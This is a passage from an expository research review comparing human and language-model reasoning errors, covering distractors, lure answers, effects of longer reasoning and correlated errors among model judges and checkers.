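The fact about Sally is a distractor, since the correct answer is no with or without it. The word "king" connects it to the possibility about Mary, and people forget about John.

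Richardson and colleagues wrote a program that generated 383 problems for which the theory predicts a fallacy. They asked 38 models what, if anything, followed from the facts in each problem, and calculated the share of each model's wrong answers that matched the prediction. This share tended to be higher in stronger models, as measured by scores on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two models' answers. The rank correlation was 0.36.

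Stronger models were no more accurate on these problems, where the average score was 41%. They also didn't give significantly more of the predicted fallacies in total, so the result concerns only the share of their errors that were predicted fallacies. For example, if one model makes 200 errors and another makes 160, and each total includes 40 predicted fallacies, the shares are 20% and 25%, even though the second model is no more prone to the fallacy.

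Reversing the order of the facts turned 68% of GPT-4.5's fallacies into correct answers, and 20% of Gemma-3-27B's. Running the models again with the original order would show how many of these answers would have changed anyway. People are also sensitive to order, and the theory explains why, since a fact can't make someone drop a possibility they haven't yet heard about.

The human answers in this comparison are mostly predictions from the theory, not answers from people who solved the same 383 problems. If the theory is wrong about some of those problems, a model could give the predicted answer without making an error that people make. Richardson and colleagues claim only that the error patterns overlap, not that people and models share a process.

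### Children's mistakes, and one that models don't make

In *Do Language Models Exhibit the Same Cognitive Biases in Problem Solving*, Opedal, Stolfo and colleagues (2024) tested older models for three weaknesses that psychologists have found in children. Each test used 500 pairs of word problems, and the two problems in each pair differed in only one respect. The researchers ran 23 comparisons per test, covering different models with and without written steps.

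The first weakness is being misled by a keyword, as in the problem about wine at Aldi and Boni. Models were misled too, with significant effects in 20 of the 23 comparisons. GPT-4 Turbo solved 90% of problems when the keyword suggested the right operation and 72% when it suggested the wrong one.

Children also find it easier to work out how many apples Alice has left after giving Bob three than how many Bob has if he has three fewer than Alice, even though the subtraction is the same. Most models had the same difficulty. GPT-4 Turbo solved 99% of problems about giving and 91% of problems about comparing.

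The last test was about carrying, which children find hard. Working out 22 − 3, unlike 25 − 3, means borrowing from the tens column. Only one of the 23 comparisons was significant. Some small Llama 2 models scored 5 to 7 points lower on problems with carrying when they answered without written steps, so carrying may have a weak effect on some models. But one of them did better on such problems when it wrote out its steps.

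Opedal and colleagues think the most plausible explanation is training data. In three public collections of word problems, they found 15 comparisons with a helpful keyword and only 3 with a misleading one. They estimated that problems about giving outnumbered those about comparing by 14 to 1. Models that learned from such text would have had more practice with the versions they found easier. The base models had both language-related weaknesses, which fits the idea that these weaknesses began in pretraining.

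Carrying is hard for people partly because they have to hold a digit in working memory. If models don't share that limit, it wouldn't make carrying hard for them. Opedal and colleagues also suggest that people and models may understand and plan word problems in similar ways but calculate differently. Their results can't distinguish between these two explanations, and the researchers didn't test children on the new problems.

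### Students' favourite wrong answers

Real exams provide better data on people, because schools and universities record which option each student chose. *Do LLMs Make Mistakes Like Students?* (Liu, Sonkar and Baraniuk, 2025) used 3,202 questions in subjects from biology to the humanities. Each had one correct option and three wrong ones, and students got 60.5% right on average. The paper tested language models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters.

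When models had to pick a letter and got it wrong, they chose the students' most common wrong option between 49% and 59% of the time. Picking a wrong option at random would give 33%. For the largest model, Qwen-72B, the figure was 59.3%, and the same kind of correction for chance as in kappa gives

$$\frac{0.593 - 0.333}{1 - 0.333} \approx 0.39$$

The agreement depended a lot on how Liu and colleagues asked the question. It was weaker when they measured how likely each model was to write out the text of each option without showing it the other options. Qwen-72B then favoured the students' most common wrong option on 42.6% of the questions it got wrong, which comes to 0.14 after the same correction.

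Even 0.39 could arise without a shared misconception. Suppose one of the three wrong options is absurd and both students and models can see this. They would then choose between the other two and agree about half the time, even if they had nothing else in common.

In *Performance and failure modes of AI chatbots on a novel concept inventory*, Tufino, Giovanzana and colleagues (2026) found less agreement on a new physics test that the models couldn't have seen in training. They gave the 21-question test to three models, 30 times each, and compared the answers with those of 267 first-year physics students. The students averaged 62%, GPT-5.2 averaged 73%, and two versions of Gemini 3 averaged 89% and 97%.

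There were 20 cases in which one of the three models got a question wrong at least once. The model's most common wrong answer matched the students' in only seven of these cases. The models were also more consistent than the students. On a question about a drone flying over a river, GPT-5.2 gave the same wrong answer all 30 times, although about 84% of students got it right.

Most of the models' errors came from misreading the drawings. GPT-5.2 described the drone as flying partly along the river when it was flying straight across, then applied the physics correctly to that mistaken description. Students seldom make that mistake, which would explain why they chose different answers. This is a good reason to expect different errors on diagrams, but it is little evidence about problems that consist only of words.

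### Riddles with the trick removed

In one test that used only words, people and models made opposite mistakes. *The Riddle Riddle* (Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues, 2026) collected 30 riddles, including one about a cowboy who arrives in town on Sunday, stays one night and leaves on Sunday. The answer is that Sunday is his horse. In the altered version he leaves on Monday, so there is nothing to explain.

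Nine models solved 85% of the real riddles but 51% of the altered ones. A group of 100 people solved 51% of the real riddles and 81% of the altered ones. Of the models' errors on altered riddles, 91% came from looking for a trick that was no longer there. People more often failed on the real riddles by taking them too literally.

The wording of the question can't by itself explain the difference between people and models. "How is this possible?" may suggest a trick, and a reader could reasonably look for one, but people got the same question and mostly answered it literally.

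Memorisation better explains the models' errors on the altered riddles. The more closely a model could reproduce a riddle from its opening words, the more likely it was to solve the original and the less likely it was to solve the altered version. The models seem to have matched the altered riddles to famous ones, while most people had no memorised answer to use. Fascendini and colleagues ran the models without extended thinking, and one model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, usually detected that the trick was gone.

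### Can anyone tell the errors apart?

In November 2026, LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues tested whether a program could distinguish human errors from models' errors (*Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale*). They used the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, a set of coloured-grid puzzles. Each puzzle shows a few grids before and after a change, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid.

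For each wrong answer, a language model tried to edit a short program that solves the puzzle correctly so that it produced exactly that answer. It succeeded for about half of people's errors and 51% to 63% of the errors by two reasoning models, one of which was run at three levels of effort. Each successful edit suggests what rule the solver may have followed.

In one puzzle, the shape that differs from the rest should turn red. In the first two examples, that shape is also the rightmost one. Many people coloured the rightmost shape, even though the third example contradicts that rule. Using the wrong feature like this was the most common type of error for people (45%) and for the models (43% to 64%). This error resembles distraction because the shape's position is irrelevant.

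LeGris and colleagues then trained three classifiers to distinguish human errors from model errors by the operations in the edited programs. Given one of each from the same puzzle, a classifier would correctly identify the human error 65% to 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. When the models were more accurate than people, the rate was 57% to 63%, which wasn't reliably better than guessing.

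This doesn't mean the errors were the same. The classifiers used only simple counts of operations, and the method left out the errors it couldn't reproduce, which may be the ones that differ most. LeGris and colleagues had also removed human answers that were probably slips in applying the right rule. There were still some differences, such as extra arithmetic in 10% to 16% of the models' errors and about 5% of people's.

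People and models often made the same type of mistake, but they tended to fail on different puzzles. The correlation between people's and models' success rates on each puzzle was only 0.30 to 0.34, compared with 0.49 to 0.82 between one model and another.

### Similar habits, different things learned

These results fit poorly with the idea that models simply copy people's mistakes, because a model that did so would take riddles too literally and would probably struggle with carrying. The results also fit poorly with the idea that the resemblance is pure coincidence, since misleading words lead both people and many models towards the same answers.

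Pattern matching can explain both findings if people and models both rely on it but have learned different patterns. Both have seen many problems in which "more" means addition, while models have memorized far more riddles. But almost any mixture of similar and different errors would fit this explanation, so the findings support it less than they seem to. A moderate correlation across problems is also weak evidence, because some problems are harder for almost any solver.

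People and models seem to share errors most when the errors depend on wording. They differ more when the error comes from reading a diagram, recalling a famous text or holding a digit in mind. A NoOp clause lowers accuracy mostly through its meaning and appears to disrupt planning, so it probably belongs with the misleading keywords. If so, people and models should often give the same tempting wrong answers to problems like the one about the kiwis.

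That prediction goes beyond the evidence, because most of these tests contain no distractor. Every number in the word problems about keywords and carrying was necessary. The card puzzles and exams had tempting wrong options but no added detail, and the altered riddles removed the trick but added nothing irrelevant. The position of a shape in a grid is irrelevant, but nobody compared the same puzzle with and without it. Only the fact about Sally's king clearly meets the definition, and the 60% figure comes only from people.

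The chips problem does contain distractors, and it could separate the cause of the error that people and models share from the cause that affects only people. People gave the lure more often when the prices were harder to add. If a model adds the prices because the problem looks like ordinary shopping, but carrying digits is no harder for it, it should give the lure about as often when the lure is $6.00 as when it is $3.50.

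## Does longer thinking remove the error in both?

People can take longer over the chips problem, and a model can write more steps before it answers. If the error comes from a hasty first impression, longer thinking should make it rarer in both. But a person or model that has misunderstood the question may reason more carefully and still get it wrong.

### The bat and the ball

Psychologists have mostly studied this with the Cognitive Reflection Test, which Shane Frederick introduced in *Cognitive Reflection and Decision Making* (2005). Its best-known question asks for the price of a ball that is $1.00 cheaper than a bat, when buying both costs $1.10. Many people say 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the total would be $1.20.

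Writing $x$ for the price of the ball in dollars gives

$$x + (x + 1.00) = 1.10$$

so $2x$ is 0.10 and the ball costs 5 cents.

The usual explanation comes from dual-process theory, in which a fast system produces the answer 10 cents and a slower one can check and override it. On this account, people who answer 10 cents didn't stop to check.

Research suggests that longer thinking doesn't always remove the error in people. In *The formation and revision of intuitions*, Meyer and Frederick (2023) tried many ways of getting people to reconsider the bat-and-ball problem. Many people kept their first answer even when shown simple arithmetic that contradicted it, so a failure to reflect doesn't explain their error.

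In *The Smart System 1*, Bence Bago and Wim De Neys (2019) asked people to answer twice. People first answered under time pressure while holding something in memory, which left little room for deliberation. They then answered again without those limits. Many who ended up with the right answer had already given it the first time, so they had no lure to override. This fits the chips problem, where most people who answered correctly said they had never added the prices.

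*A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (2026) explains deliberation without a separate slow system, as a learned habit of producing one thought after another. A second task disrupts deliberation because it repeatedly takes over the limited workspace that the thoughts pass through. If this is right, human deliberation partly resembles a model's chain of thought. But a model's written steps stay in its context, so a second task can't push them out.

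### Lures that came and went

Early chatbots gave the tempting wrong answer to these questions more often than people did. In *Thinking Fast and Slow in Large Language Models*, Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski (2022) wrote 150 questions modelled on Frederick's three and gave them to people and to a series of OpenAI models. In one, a potato and a camera cost $1.40 together, and the potato costs $1 more than the camera. The camera costs 20 cents, but the tempting answer is 40 cents.

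| Solver | Correct | Lure |
|---|---|---|
| People | 38% | 55% |
| GPT-3 (davinci-003) | 5% | 80% |
| GPT-3, told to use algebra | 28% | 29% |
| GPT-4 | 96% | 0% |
| GPT-4, told not to explain its reasoning | 88% | 10% |

Smaller and older models gave the lure answer less than 5% of the time, mostly because they couldn't interpret the questions well enough to produce it. Lure answers became more common as models improved, and then almost disappeared.

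Writing out steps helped GPT-3 avoid the lure, but its share of other wrong answers rose from 15% to 43%. GPT-4 usually wrote out steps without being asked, yet it still got most questions right when it couldn't, so thinking at length can't have been the main reason it avoided the lure.

GPT-4 may have already known this kind of question. The potato and camera problem is the bat and ball problem with different nouns and numbers, and anyone who has seen enough solutions can subtract the difference from the total and halve the result. Hagendorff and colleagues found that GPT-3's accuracy on questions of this type rose from 0% to about 78% when the prompt included 30 solved examples. A model that has read thousands of discussions of the bat and ball problem could likewise apply the method without reconsidering anything, so a correct answer to a familiar question is poor evidence of reflection.

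Familiarity with a question also affects people's answers. In *Imperfectly Imperfect*, Weatherhead, Belbasis and colleagues (2026) gave 473 adults a published test of four questions and a new test of four less familiar ones. On the new test, 41.1% of answers were lures and 36.1% were correct. People who said they had seen a question before gave the lure 16% of the time, compared with 45% for those who hadn't, though people who had seen the question may also have been keener on puzzles.

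One question on the published test contains a distractor. It asks how much dirt is in a hole three feet deep, wide and long, and is much like Lawson and colleagues' question about the empty box. The lure is 27 cubic feet, and 48% of people gave that answer. Even among those who had seen the question before, 39% did.

### Models playing characters

The same study gave both tests to newer models, and GPT-5.6 Sol gave only one lure in 2,400 answers. However, the study was testing whether models could stand in for human participants, not how well they solve problems. Each prompt told the model to answer as a particular person, with a stated age, personality and level of cognitive reflection, so a model that imitated a careless person well was supposed to give lures.

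Some models gave lures as answers. Claude Fable 5 did so in 36.2% of its answers, close to the human rate. For four other models, the researchers compared how often they gave lures with thinking turned on and off, using the same 150 characters each time.

| Model | Thinking on | Thinking off |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 17.3% | 2.3% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 12.7% | 1.1% |
| DeepSeek V4-Flash | 1.4% | 1.2% |
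| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.1% | 0.0% |

In two of the models, turning thinking off removed most of the lure answers. Dual-process theory predicts the opposite for people. But imitating someone's mistake takes planning, and thinking may have let these models work out both the right answer and the error their character would make.

Other results support this reading. Claude Sonnet 4.6 never gave a lure until a prompt told it that plausible wrong answers counted as playing the role correctly, and then it gave lures 10% of the time. The models that did give lures gave them much less often when the character was described as more reflective. Their characters' scores on the two tests also correlated at 0.88 or higher, compared with 0.36 for people. These models seem to have set one level of ability for each character and applied it to every question, whereas different people are tempted by different questions.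 Researchers would need to run the same questions without the characters to find out whether thinking causes or prevents genuine lures.

A second look doesn't guarantee a correction either. In *Illusions of reflection*, Weatherhead, Salim and Belbasis (2025) asked eight models to write new questions for the Cognitive Reflection Test. When a question failed, the model had to explain what was wrong and try again. The share of acceptable questions rose from 23% to 44%, but 85% of the failed second attempts had the same kind of fault as the first. Models marketed for their reasoning did no better than the rest. Meyer and Frederick's participants also kept their mistakes after reconsidering, although their task was to answer questions rather than write them.

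### Counting to two

Longer thinking can also create errors. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) used an easy counting question. They told the model that it had an apple and an orange, added up to five distractors, such as statements about probabilities, and asked how many fruits it had. The correct answer was always 2.

The researchers varied the length of the reasoning in two ways. They set a reasoning budget for each answer, and separately they let each model answer every question five times and ranked the answers from shortest to longest. Claude Opus 4 was almost always right with little or no reasoning, but as its reasoning got longer, its accuracy fell to between 85% and 90%, or to about 80% when the distractors were snippets of computer code. OpenAI's o3 was steadier on the statements about probabilities, perhaps partly because it wrote less.

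DeepSeek R1's accuracy dropped the most. With five distractors, its shortest answers were right about 70% of the time and its longest only 30%. But its accuracy barely changed when the researchers set its reasoning budget. R1 may have written more because it was already making errors, in which case the extra length didn't cause them. Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell with longer reasoning whether or not the researchers set the budget, so for that model the extra reasoning itself probably did harm.

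The models' written reasoning shows how this happened. They started on the distractors, considered the simple answer, and then went back to the distractors. They also tried to use everything in the prompt, as one would expect if they had learned the schoolbook convention or assumed every detail was there for a reason.

A variation on the task supports the pattern-matching explanation. Gema and colleagues wrote trivial questions that looked like famous puzzles. One says that in a room of $n$ people there is a 50.7% chance that at least two share a birthday, and then asks how many rooms there are. Models often recognised the birthday paradox and started on its complicated solution. When the researchers set the reasoning budget, adding distractors made the models more accurate, most clearly o3, apparently because the famous puzzle became harder to recognise. If distractors did harm only by adding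 material to process, they should have made the models less accurate.

These results don't clearly extend to word problems. Models stayed highly accurate when they reasoned longer on four standard sets of arithmetic problems, including the one Shi and colleagues built by adding irrelevant sentences. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* is also more than a year old, and Anthropic has replaced Claude Opus 4 several times since.

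Other research also finds mixed results. The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that accuracy often rises and then falls as reasoning gets longer. *BrainBench* (2026), a test of common sense, found that extended thinking helped on questions about what people mean in social situations but hurt on some questions about everyday physics, where the model's first answer was sometimes right.

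### Length or content

Distractors that resemble the question seem to prompt the most unhelpful reasoning. Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in the Noise*, added irrelevant material to 11 existing tests. Gemini 2.5 Pro's average score fell from 77.8 to 70.8 with a random document and to 48.0 with a distractor written to look relevant. On one set of competition mathematics problems, though, the relevant-looking distractor lowered its score by less than five points.

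Across the tests, models wrote more and got less right as the distractor became more similar to the question. Similar problems also did more harm than dissimilar ones in CogLoadBench. Longer distractors didn't lead to longer answers, so the extra writing wasn't just a response to having more to read. But a similar distractor could cause both the errors and the extra writing, without the writing causing the errors.

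In *Understanding the Effects of Distractors on Reasoning Vision-Language Models*, Bae, Ok and colleagues (2025) added irrelevant objects to images and irrelevant sentences to questions about them. The extra sentences made the models reason longer and answer less accurately, as in the fruit task. The extra objects also lowered accuracy, but the models' reasoning stayed about the same length.

The content of the reasoning changed. When a model was asked to identify the main object in a picture, it was right more than 97% of the time if less than a fifth of the details it mentioned belonged to distractors, but almost never if more than half did. Accuracy rose when Bae and colleagues stopped the final answer from drawing on the distractor details in the model's reasoning, and fell when they blocked the details about the main object. So the written details influenced the answer, and weren't just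 an account of a decision the model had already made.

*Are Reasoning Vision-Language Models Robust to Semantic Visual Distractions?* (Sun, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) compared reasoning models with the ordinary models they were built from. An irrelevant detail in the picture lowered one ordinary model's accuracy by 6.3 percentage points and that of its five reasoning versions by 8.1 to 12.8 points. Blur and other damage to the image affected the reasoning versions about as much as the original, so their image perception was probably no worse. GPT-5's accuracy fell by only 3.6 points. It mentioned the irrelevant detail in 53% of its wrong answers and 9% of its right ones, but ordinary models also mentioned such details more often when they were wrong.

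On word problems in Bangla, reasoning models lost less accuracy to distractors than most ordinary models did. In *DAGGER*, two reasoning models lost 14 to 20 points when problems contained distractors, while ordinary models that wrote out their steps lost up to 41. These were different models, however, so the gap can't be attributed to longer thinking alone. One ordinary model lost only 3 points on one collection, but it had solved just 26% of those problems without distractors.

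A comparison within a single model is more informative. Gemma 3 (12 billion parameters) had to list each quantity in a problem, mark whether it was a distractor, and state how the relevant quantities depended on one another, instead of writing ordinary steps. A program then did the calculation. The table shows the model's results on the larger of the two collections, before any special training.

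| Method | Plain problems | With distractors | Average length with distractors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary written steps | 72.3% | 48.7% | 612 tokens |
| Marking each quantity | 74.2% | 61.1% | 299 tokens |

With the new method, irrelevant details reduced the model's accuracy by about half as much, and the model wrote half as much text. Having a program do the arithmetic may have helped, but accuracy on the plain problems hardly changed, so most of the benefit probably came from making the model judge which details were relevant. On the smaller collection, the method also halved the drop in accuracy, but it lowered accuracy on the plain problems.

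Sometimes thinking makes almost no difference. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) tested how four models judge sources of information, with thinking on and off. In both modes, specious numbers swayed the models about as much as a plausible account of the source's methods did. The paper concludes that the weakness is present before reasoning starts and that reasoning doesn't correct it.

### When thinking hurts people

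People can also do worse by thinking more. In *Mind Your Step (by Step)* (2024), Ryan Liu and colleagues gave models tasks on which psychologists had found this effect. Ku and colleagues describe three tasks on which putting thoughts into words lowers the performance of both people and models. Two of these are recognising a face among others that fit the same description, and learning labels for a set of objects when some are exceptions to the rule.

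The third uses strings of letters that follow hidden rules. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) explains that people study some examples and then judge whether new strings fit. They can often do this without being able to state the rules. Reasoning in words may lead both people and models to rely on rules they can express, even when those rules are wrong.

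None of these tasks is a word problem with a distractor, but tests of the dilution effect are closer to one. Tetlock and Boettger's students thought more when they expected to explain their thinking, and irrelevant facts swayed them more. Gema and colleagues found a similar effect when they asked Claude Opus 4 to predict students' grades from their habits. Hours of study were by far the best guide, but as the model reasoned for longer, its predictions depended less on study and more on sleep and stress. The effect largely went away when the prompt included examples of other students with their grades.

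The parallel is weaker for lures. When people get the bat-and-ball problem wrong, the lure usually comes to mind first, and further thought sometimes corrects it. Claude Opus 4 started with the right number of fruits and abandoned it as it kept reasoning. People asked to count an apple and an orange would presumably say two and stop, but Gema and colleagues didn't test people.

A long chain of thought also may not be a good measure of effort. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) found that R1 wrote more about sentences that people find hard to understand, which looks like a human response to difficulty. But it often wrote around 1,000 tokens about simple sentences too, and much of its reasoning was repetitive.

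Liu and colleagues tested three more tasks on which deliberation hurts people and found that written reasoning had mixed effects on models. One task was to choose between options that each had many features. People deliberating over such a choice can lose track of some features while they weigh others, but a model can access the whole list at every step.

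## What each explanation means for checking AI work

Longer thinking doesn't reliably stop solvers from using irrelevant details, so anyone who depends on a model's answers needs some way to catch its errors. But a person or another model checking the work could be misled by the same detail as the original model.

### How many errors get past a checker

An error gets through when the model makes it and the checker misses it:

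$$P(\text{undetected error}) = P(\text{model errs}) \times P(\text{checker misses it} \mid \text{model errs})$$

The last term covers only the questions the model got wrong, so a checker's overall accuracy doesn't determine it. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model answers 500 questions and gets 100 wrong. Two checkers work out every answer themselves and accept the model's answer if it matches theirs. Each also gets 100 wrong, but the first checker's errors are unrelated to the model's, while the second tends to fall for the same lures as the model. Assume also that whenever a checker and the model both get a question wrong, they give the same wrong answer.

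| Checker | Model's errors missed | Correct answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 20 of 100 | 80 of 400 |
| Drawn to the same lures | 60 of 100 | 40 of 400 |

The two checkers are equally accurate, but the second lets through three times as many errors. It also disagrees with the model 80 times, compared with 160 for the first, which could make it look more reliable.

When a checker and a model have the same error rate $e$, the checker fails on a fraction $e + \varphi(1-e)$ of the questions the model gets wrong. The correlation between their errors, $\varphi$, is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if both fail on exactly the same questions. For the second checker, $\varphi$ is 0.5.

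If a checker and a model make different mistakes, their answers won't match, and the mismatch reveals a problem. Lures remove this protection by leading both to the same wrong answer. Most wrong answers to the chips problem were the lure, so two people who both got it wrong would usually agree.

### Errors that models share

Developers often use one model to judge another's answers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models choose the same option when both are wrong. On one set of 14,042 multiple-choice questions, pairs drawn from 71 models did so 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked randomly among the wrong options. On another set, with 349 models and more options per question, the figures were 42% and 13%.

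Random choice is a lenient baseline, since solvers can rule out absurd options. But the overlap was also greater between more accurate models, even after Kim and colleagues allowed for shared companies, designs and sizes. When they used one model's answers as the answer key for the others, weaker models scored too high, because the key marked a wrong answer as correct whenever both models had made the same mistake. Stronger models scored too low, because the key marked some of their correct answers as wrong.

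Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, developed a measure called CAPA. Like kappa, it corrects for chance, but it counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement, and it uses the probability that each model gives to every option. Observed agreement on a question is

$$\sum_i p_1(o_i)\,p_2(o_i)$$

where $p_1(o_i)$ and $p_2(o_i)$ are the probabilities that the two models give to option $o_i$. If one model splits its probability 70% to 30% between two options and the other splits it 60% to 40%, their agreement is 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.4, or 0.54.

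Nine models then judged written answers from 39 models without an answer key. Judges gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84. Some of that correlation reflects accuracy, since good models resemble good judges, but correlations of 0.35 to 0.65 remained after Goel and colleagues controlled for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of answers from the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B as correct and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although Llama had scored 51% on multiple-choice versions of the questions and the small Qwen model 41%.

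Goel and colleagues also sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those in its group from other developers. The more accurate models made more similar errors, and question difficulty explained little of this trend. Goel and colleagues didn't experimentally vary how similar the models were, so they can't show that similarity causes the biased judgments.

These models are now old, but newer ones also fail together. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave 330 mathematics problems to 67 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, and every model got the same 17 (5.2%) wrong. The correlations between pairs of models predicted that all of them would fail on only about 2% of the problems, so measuring pairs can understate how often all the models fail together. Some of the 17 could be due to mistakes in the answer key, which would also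 make every model appear wrong.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, calculated how many independent opinions a panel of models is worth. For $k$ judges whose errors have an average correlation of $\bar\varphi$, the number is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\bar\varphi}$$

Nine models judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.391, so the panel was equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. The models were unanimous on 319 of 1,000 items and wrong on 9.1% of those, whereas independent judges would have been wrong on about 0.02%. Asking the models to reason step by step raised the correlation to 0.456 and lowered the panel's accuracy from 72.0% to 69.2%.

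Kohli estimates that panels of people doing the same tasks are worth four to six independent judges. The comparison favours people, though, because the "correct" answer was the one most of 100 people had chosen.

Panels of AI systems can still help. For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best AI system found 71 and all the systems together found 93, though Litvak didn't count false alarms. The seven errors that every system missed were all places where he had deleted something.

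### People checking models

People's errors also overlap with models' errors, but less than models' errors overlap with each other. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, gave 3,957 questions to people and to two models, Sonnet from Anthropic and Gemini from Google. The tasks included spotting deception and unsafe plans. Groups of three people, deciding by vote, were about as accurate as Sonnet (62.5% against 65.3%). People's errors correlated with the models' errors at about 0.41, while the two models' errors correlated with each other at 0.60.

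People working alone were right 36.7% of the time on the questions Sonnet got wrong, compared with about 76% on those it got right. If they had checked Sonnet's work by answering the questions themselves, they would have been wrong on about 63 of every 100 questions it missed, though they might still have caught some of those errors because their wrong answer differed from Sonnet's.

People did worse on the questions Sonnet got wrong when they were shown three possible answers from it, getting only 20.6% right. They did better on the questions Sonnet got right, so their overall accuracy hardly changed, which hid the drop on the others. Shi, Christ and colleagues caution that their comparison doesn't establish that the suggestions caused the difference.

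Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, found a similar pattern with GPT-5-mini, whose suggestions clearly helped people only when the model was right. People tended to fixate on the first of two suggestions, even when the second was correct, so a wrong suggestion can itself be a distractor.

Reviewers did better in a legal task. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), people used an AI assistant to check cases against a list of requirements. They caught most, but not all, of the AI's bad recommendations, and the correct recommendations helped more than the bad ones hurt. Checking one stated requirement at a time may be easier than judging a whole answer.

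The kind of error also matters. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) planted errors in written reasoning about moral situations and asked 800 people and six models to find them.

| Error in the reasoning | People who noticed | Detection by the six models |
|---|---|---|
| A missing step | 39% | 30–68% |
| A contradiction | 69% | 70–94% |
| An invented detail | 66% | 50–88% |

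Both did worst on missing steps, as in Litvak's test. Subtracting five small kiwis adds a step, which should be easier to notice than a missing one, but only if the checker doesn't think the step belongs there. People also detected fewer errors when the reasoning sounded confident (41%) than when it sounded tentative (50%).

### Judges and the look of an answer

An irrelevant feature of the answer can also mislead a checker. Zhao, Wang and Chen (2026), in *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention*, gave models pairs of answers with the same content, but added source labels and other signs of evidence to one answer in each pair. The correct verdict was a tie, but GPT-5.5 preferred the answer with the additions 85.8% of the time on one set of questions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V4-Flash did so about half the time. Extra length didn't explain the effect, and the models often described the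 answer with the additions as better supported.

In *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026) compared how models and people judged 12,249 pairs of answers to scientific questions. When one answer's range of sources was wider by one standard deviation, researchers were 1.8 percentage points more likely to choose it, and four model judges were 5.2 to 7.5 points more likely to. Two of the models also strongly preferred longer answers, while the researchers showed no clear preference. However, a wider range of sources may make an answer better, and only the researchers could open the sources to check.

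In a different task, *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (2026) found that models scored short passages lower than longer ones, even when both meant the same thing. People may have different weaknesses. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) reports that human evaluators often skimmed answers or looked for keywords, much as weak solvers do with word problems.

### What would make a checker less distractible

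None of these studies gave checkers a solution that had gone wrong because of an irrelevant detail in the problem. The remedies below are therefore inferences from the four explanations, supported in places by results on other kinds of error.

If models became distractible by learning from human text, a checker from another company may have the same weakness, because companies train their models on much of the same writing. Kohli's results fit this explanation, since errors were almost as strongly correlated between models from different companies as between models from the same one. Training the checker on different material would be more promising. Yang and colleagues' small model became much less distractible after training on problems full of distractors, and a checker could be trained the same way.

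The two models' errors were more like each other than like people's errors, which is hard to explain if models inherited their errors from people. Models may share weaknesses that people don't have. But human answers also vary through carelessness, which would lower the correlation between people's and models' errors even if both had the same underlying habits.

If pattern matching is the explanation, one way to test a checker is to change one irrelevant phrase in the problem. Suppose a solution to the kiwi problem subtracts five and answers 185. The tester could show the checker this solution with the original problem, and again with a version in which Oliver picked those five kiwis before lunch. The solution is wrong both times, so a checker that accepts it only when the five kiwis are "smaller than average" is responding to the wording. Zhao and colleagues tested judges in a similar way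 by changing only an answer's presentation.

Another test is to ask the question in reverse. Studdiford and Lupyan found that people and models could work out where Ali must be if he pushes on a wagon and it moves, but systematically went wrong when told that he was in the wagon and asked whether pushing on it would make it move. For the kiwis, a checker could start from 185 and subtract the 102 picked on Friday and Saturday, which leaves 83 for Sunday, five fewer than the problem states. Neither test can prove that a checker is right, because a checker can be consistently wrong.

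If checkers use a detail because they assume it matters, clearer instructions should help. The instructions could say that some details may be irrelevant and define what counts, such as "include kiwis of every size". Telling judges to ignore citations worked in Zhao and colleagues' tests. On pairs of nearly equal answers, GPT-5.5 had chosen the slightly worse answer, which had citations, 50.5% of the time, and the strictest instructions cut this to zero. But strict instructions also made judges declare ties when one answer was clearly better reasoned.

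Instructions don't always change a model's judgments much. When Hou and colleagues told their model judges not to favour length, at least 97% of their choices stayed the same. Park and colleagues found that a prompt aimed at missing steps raised detection from 31% to 90%, but also made the checker report errors in half of the sound solutions. A prompt that listed the types of error raised detection to 79% with no more false alarms than the general prompt.

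Removing the irrelevant material may work better than warning about it. Zhao and colleagues had a model rewrite each answer without its citations, keeping the reasoning, and then compare the rewritten versions. Judges picked the better-reasoned answer at least 96.5% of the time. Removing irrelevant facts also ended the dilution effect in Kemmelmeier's experiments. With word problems, though, the model that removes the details could misjudge which ones matter.

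If people and models make mistakes for different reasons, a team of people and models should catch more errors than a team of models alone. Shi, Christ and colleagues' results support this in principle. Someone who always knew which answer to trust would get 78.0% of questions right when choosing between people's answers and Sonnet's, and 74.9% when choosing between Sonnet's and Gemini's.

When a person and a model disagree, nobody knows which answer to trust. People were right and Sonnet wrong on 12.7% of questions, while Sonnet was right and people wrong on 15.5%, so always siding with the person would add more errors than it fixed. Shi, Christ and colleagues tried 260 ways of choosing by confidence, and the results averaged 0.3 points below the better of the two sources. Xu and colleagues gained only 0.4 points by combining people with GPT-5-mini. A different signal, such as Gupta and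 colleagues' load score, might help by marking messy prompts for a second look.

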